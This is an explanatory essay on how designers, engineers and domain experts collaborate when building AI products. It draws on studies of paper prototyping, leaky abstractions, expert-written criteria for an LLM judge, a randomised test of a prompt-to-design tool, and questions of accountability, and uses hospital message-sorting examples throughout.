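3. Make a paper interface with the users' photos, while the engineer fills in a card for each of the model's abilities, listing its inputs, outputs and training data (30 minutes).
4. List the errors that could occur (15 minutes).
5. Add explanations (20 minutes).
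6. Let users give feedback that could improve the model (15 minutes).
7. Decide how to tell users what to expect (10 minutes).

At the end of the third step, the pair laid tracing paper over the interface and marked where each part used the model. Changes to the interface required changes to the model, and vice versa. For example, one designer wanted the small preview of each photo to show why the system had suggested deleting it, so the model would have to output its reasons as well as its choice.

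The photos gave the pairs something specific to disagree about. When an engineer suggested keeping pictures in which people smiled, the designer pointed out that someone who had had a stroke might not be smiling. Another engineer worried that, with only "keep" and "delete" buttons, a user might keep a photo of a girl with her eyes closed because she looked cute, and the model would wrongly learn that her eyes were open. The engineer proposed a third button, meaning "yes, eyes closed, but I still want it". That button is part of the interface and also labels training data, so neither profession could have designed it well alone.

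The researchers turned their observations into a process model with two parallel tracks. While the designer describes a situation, the engineer defines what the model should do in it. The designer then works out how the user would judge a photo, and the engineer translates that judgment into features and rules. Finally, the designer draws the interface and the engineer specifies the model's inputs and outputs. They compare their work at each level, before either has built anything expensive.

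The process is attractive, but the evidence for it is limited. Nobody trained a model, the task was deliberately easy, and the researchers had chosen the photos. Four of the designers had no more than four months' experience. There was no comparison group of pairs working in the usual way. In one session, the designer learned so much about the model that the interface became very complicated.

An engineer's advice can also go out of date. One engineer doubted that even the best models could explain in words why certain photos belonged together, which current models do easily. Pairs repeating the exercise today could check such doubts immediately by giving the photos to a model.

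### Abstractions that leak

In software engineering, an *abstraction* hides details so that people can use a component without understanding how it works. An abstraction "leaks" when those details show through, which engineers normally consider a fault. *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* uses *leaky abstraction* to mean an improvised document or prototype that shows one profession's low-level details to the other. Teams made these deliberately, because the usual abstractions hid things they needed to know.

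Designers gave engineers videos of user tests, rough storyboards, and the guides they used to categorise interview notes, which helped people label training data consistently. Engineers gave designers spreadsheets of raw model output and annotated drawings of screens to explain what the software was doing behind them. One designer asked for an interaction based on ten facial expressions. The engineers tried these in a prototype without the product's graphics and found that three didn't work reliably. They told the designer to drop those three and offered two that worked but weren't on the list.

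At the hospital, the leak could be a spreadsheet of 200 real messages, shared with patients' permission and with their names removed. Beside each message, the engineer lists the label the sorter assigned and the scores for all the labels. The designer notices that requests for tablets score about 51% for "urgent" and 49% for "routine". On the finished screen, those messages would have looked as certain as any others. With the spreadsheet, she can show the engineer that the scores are nearly tied on the same messages that nurses complain about, and they can discuss adding a fourth pile before anyone designs a screen with three.

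Unlike most boundary objects, the spreadsheet requires the designer to look at the engineer's details, but only while they affect a particular decision. Interviewees said that successful teams also kept their specifications vague at first. These teams tested unfinished versions together and settled more of the design as they learned, so they needed fewer leaks towards the end.

Sharing everything would leave engineers sorting through irrelevant design details, as developers in the survey by Feng, Li and Zhang already had to. The evidence for leaky abstractions comes entirely from interviews. Confidentiality agreements prevented some participants from showing the documents they described, and nobody measured whether the products turned out better.

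### Experts who are neither designers nor engineers

A nurse knows things about urgent messages that neither the designer nor the engineer does. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) studied how a development team handled this kind of expert knowledge. For 12 weeks in 2025, one of the researchers worked within a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The team's UX project manager, technical lead and software engineer met every day. They had more difficulty getting knowledge from the university's teaching consultants into the chatbot than working with each other.

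The team first hoped to record real consultations, but recording them might have damaged the trust between consultants and lecturers. It then staged conversations with four people, which produced too little material. The developers next built a program that simulated a lecturer asking for advice, and 18 experts typed replies to it. This yielded more than 130 dialogues, still too few for training, so the team generated 1,000 artificial ones modelled on them. Nobody checked the artificial dialogues directly before training, although the team evaluated the resulting chatbot.

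To evaluate the chatbot, the team used a second language model as a judge. Six experts, working in pairs, spent 90 minutes improving the judge's criteria. Some found it hard to remember that they were assessing the criteria and not the chatbot. They also couldn't see new scores immediately after changing a criterion, and they made mostly small edits. The team then asked experts to rate the chatbot's replies themselves, but this was so tedious that the developers took over, thinking they now had a fair idea of what the experts would say.

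A handoff had therefore reappeared between the experts and the developers. The experts supplied dialogues and criteria, which other people and a language model applied. One consultant was uneasy about giving the system "all my tips and tricks". The study followed one small team and ended before the chatbot was in regular use, so the effect on lecturers is unknown. The hospital could at least avoid the delay in feedback. When a nurse rewrites the definition of "urgent", the team could run the sorter on 50 messages while she is still in the room and show her what changed.

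### Do prompt-to-design tools remove the handoff?

A prompt-to-design tool turns a description of a screen, typed in a chat, into a working prototype with its code. A designer could give engineers a program instead of a picture, and a product manager could make a screen without a designer. AI is a design tool here, whether or not the product itself uses AI.

*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) tested one of these tools, Figma Make, in a randomised experiment with 50 product designers and 50 product managers. Half of each group could use it, and the other half edited by hand. Everyone had to change a social media app to match a picture of the finished design. The table compares people who had the tool with people who didn't. Times are only for those who finished a task, and an asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

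| Task | Designers' time | Product managers' time | Product managers who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a dark version of a screen | 1 min 21 s longer* | 3 min 13 s shorter* | 9 percentage points more* |
| Add an item to a menu | 1 min 10 s shorter* | 4 min 34 s shorter | 13 points more* |
| Make a comment panel that opens when tapped | 7 min 41 s shorter | 15 min shorter | 38 points more |

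The tool reduced the time taken by about 20% on average across the three tasks, and product managers gained most. The result for designers is less certain. Their total saving was seven and a half minutes in one analysis, which was barely statistically significant, and three minutes in another, which was not significant. The time savings are also hard to interpret because the tool helped more product managers finish the hardest task, so the people who finished with it may have been less skilled, on average, than those who finished without it.

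All the researchers worked for Figma, although an outside firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions. More importantly for the handoff, participants copied a design someone else had already worked out, and no engineer had to use the result. The experiment is good evidence that product managers can now make screens they couldn't make before, but it can't show that the product needs less joint work.

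The tools may make a handoff harder in some ways. When the dental clinic's designer forgot to draw a week with no free slots, a developer would at least notice the missing screen. A generated booking page will show something for that week, perhaps an empty calendar, even if nobody has thought about it. At the hospital, a product manager might generate a list of high-risk patients with a column headed "likely cause of emergency", filled with plausible examples, even though the risk model doesn't predict causes. Because the page works, it looks nearly finished, and an engineer has to discover which parts depend on data that don't exist.

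Stewart and colleagues cite research in which programmers using an AI agent worked faster at first but produced poorer code, which slowed them down later. If the same happens with AI-generated screens, engineers will receive more prototypes and spend more time checking them. Engineers would then have to work out what a prototype's maker intended, rather than have a designer explain a drawing to them.

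The tools are more helpful when they connect to the product's real model, because designers and engineers can then look at the same outputs, much as they did when writing prompts together. People also use language models in different ways. *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design* (2026) reports on pairs who designed software with a language model available, whose role ranged from none to information source, generator and producer. Designers' experience didn't appear to affect the role they gave it, so a company can't assume that its senior staff will treat generated work more cautiously.

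### What joint work costs

Many companies lack the people that close collaboration requires. In Yang and colleagues' 2018 study, designers with little access to data scientists considered fewer ideas and fell back on familiar ones such as recommendations and reminders. A data scientist who spent half a day a week with each of ten product teams would have no time left to build anything. Current models reduce this problem because a designer can try a rough idea herself before asking an expert. She will probably still need an expert to find out how often the idea fails. A company can also easily come to depend on a few people who bridge the professions, as happened with fairness.

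Joint work also seems to take longer. Some of the machine-learning projects in the 2018 study had lasted more than four years, though that included time spent improving products after release. Leaving the specification open is inconvenient for anyone who has to set a budget or train nurses by a certain date. But designers can still draw the parts that don't depend on the model, such as the page where nurses sign in, and hand them off as usual.

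When several people make a decision together, it can be unclear who is responsible for it. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar worry about language models among 33 designers and developers interviewed at three large technology companies. Participants were usually comfortable with a model as a *tool*, whose suggestions a person reviewed and answered for. They hesitated when it became more like a *teammate* that contributed to judgements, except in work such as brainstorming, where a person still made the final choice. Some teams abandoned systems that worked well, because they couldn't establish who was accountable. One engineer said the breakthrough was making the role clearer rather than making the model better.

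The same problem can arise between people. Suppose a designer, an engineer and a nurse together choose the score above which a message counts as urgent, and an emergency is then classed as routine. Each can point out that the other two agreed. The hospital could have all three discuss the threshold, make one person responsible for approving it, and record the reasons. That person also needs time to review the results, or they won't be able to act on that responsibility.

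Some teams have no engineer who can change the model because they bought it from a supplier. A manager interviewed for *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* described reading the raw output of such a system and writing new labels that users would understand. Relabelling works when the system's categories are right and only their names are wrong. If a purchased sorting system puts chest pain and requests for tablets in the same category, nurses would like the new label "answer today", but it would endanger the patient with chest pain. The hospital would need a separate check for emergencies or a different supplier.

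The hospital team could fix its list of unchangeable risk factors because its engineers could change the algorithm. A team that had bought the system might only have been able to hide the useless entries. Before buying a system, the hospital could ask to test it on its own messages, see the score behind each label, and receive notice before the supplier changes the model. A designer who joins after the hospital signs the contract will probably be too late to ask for these.
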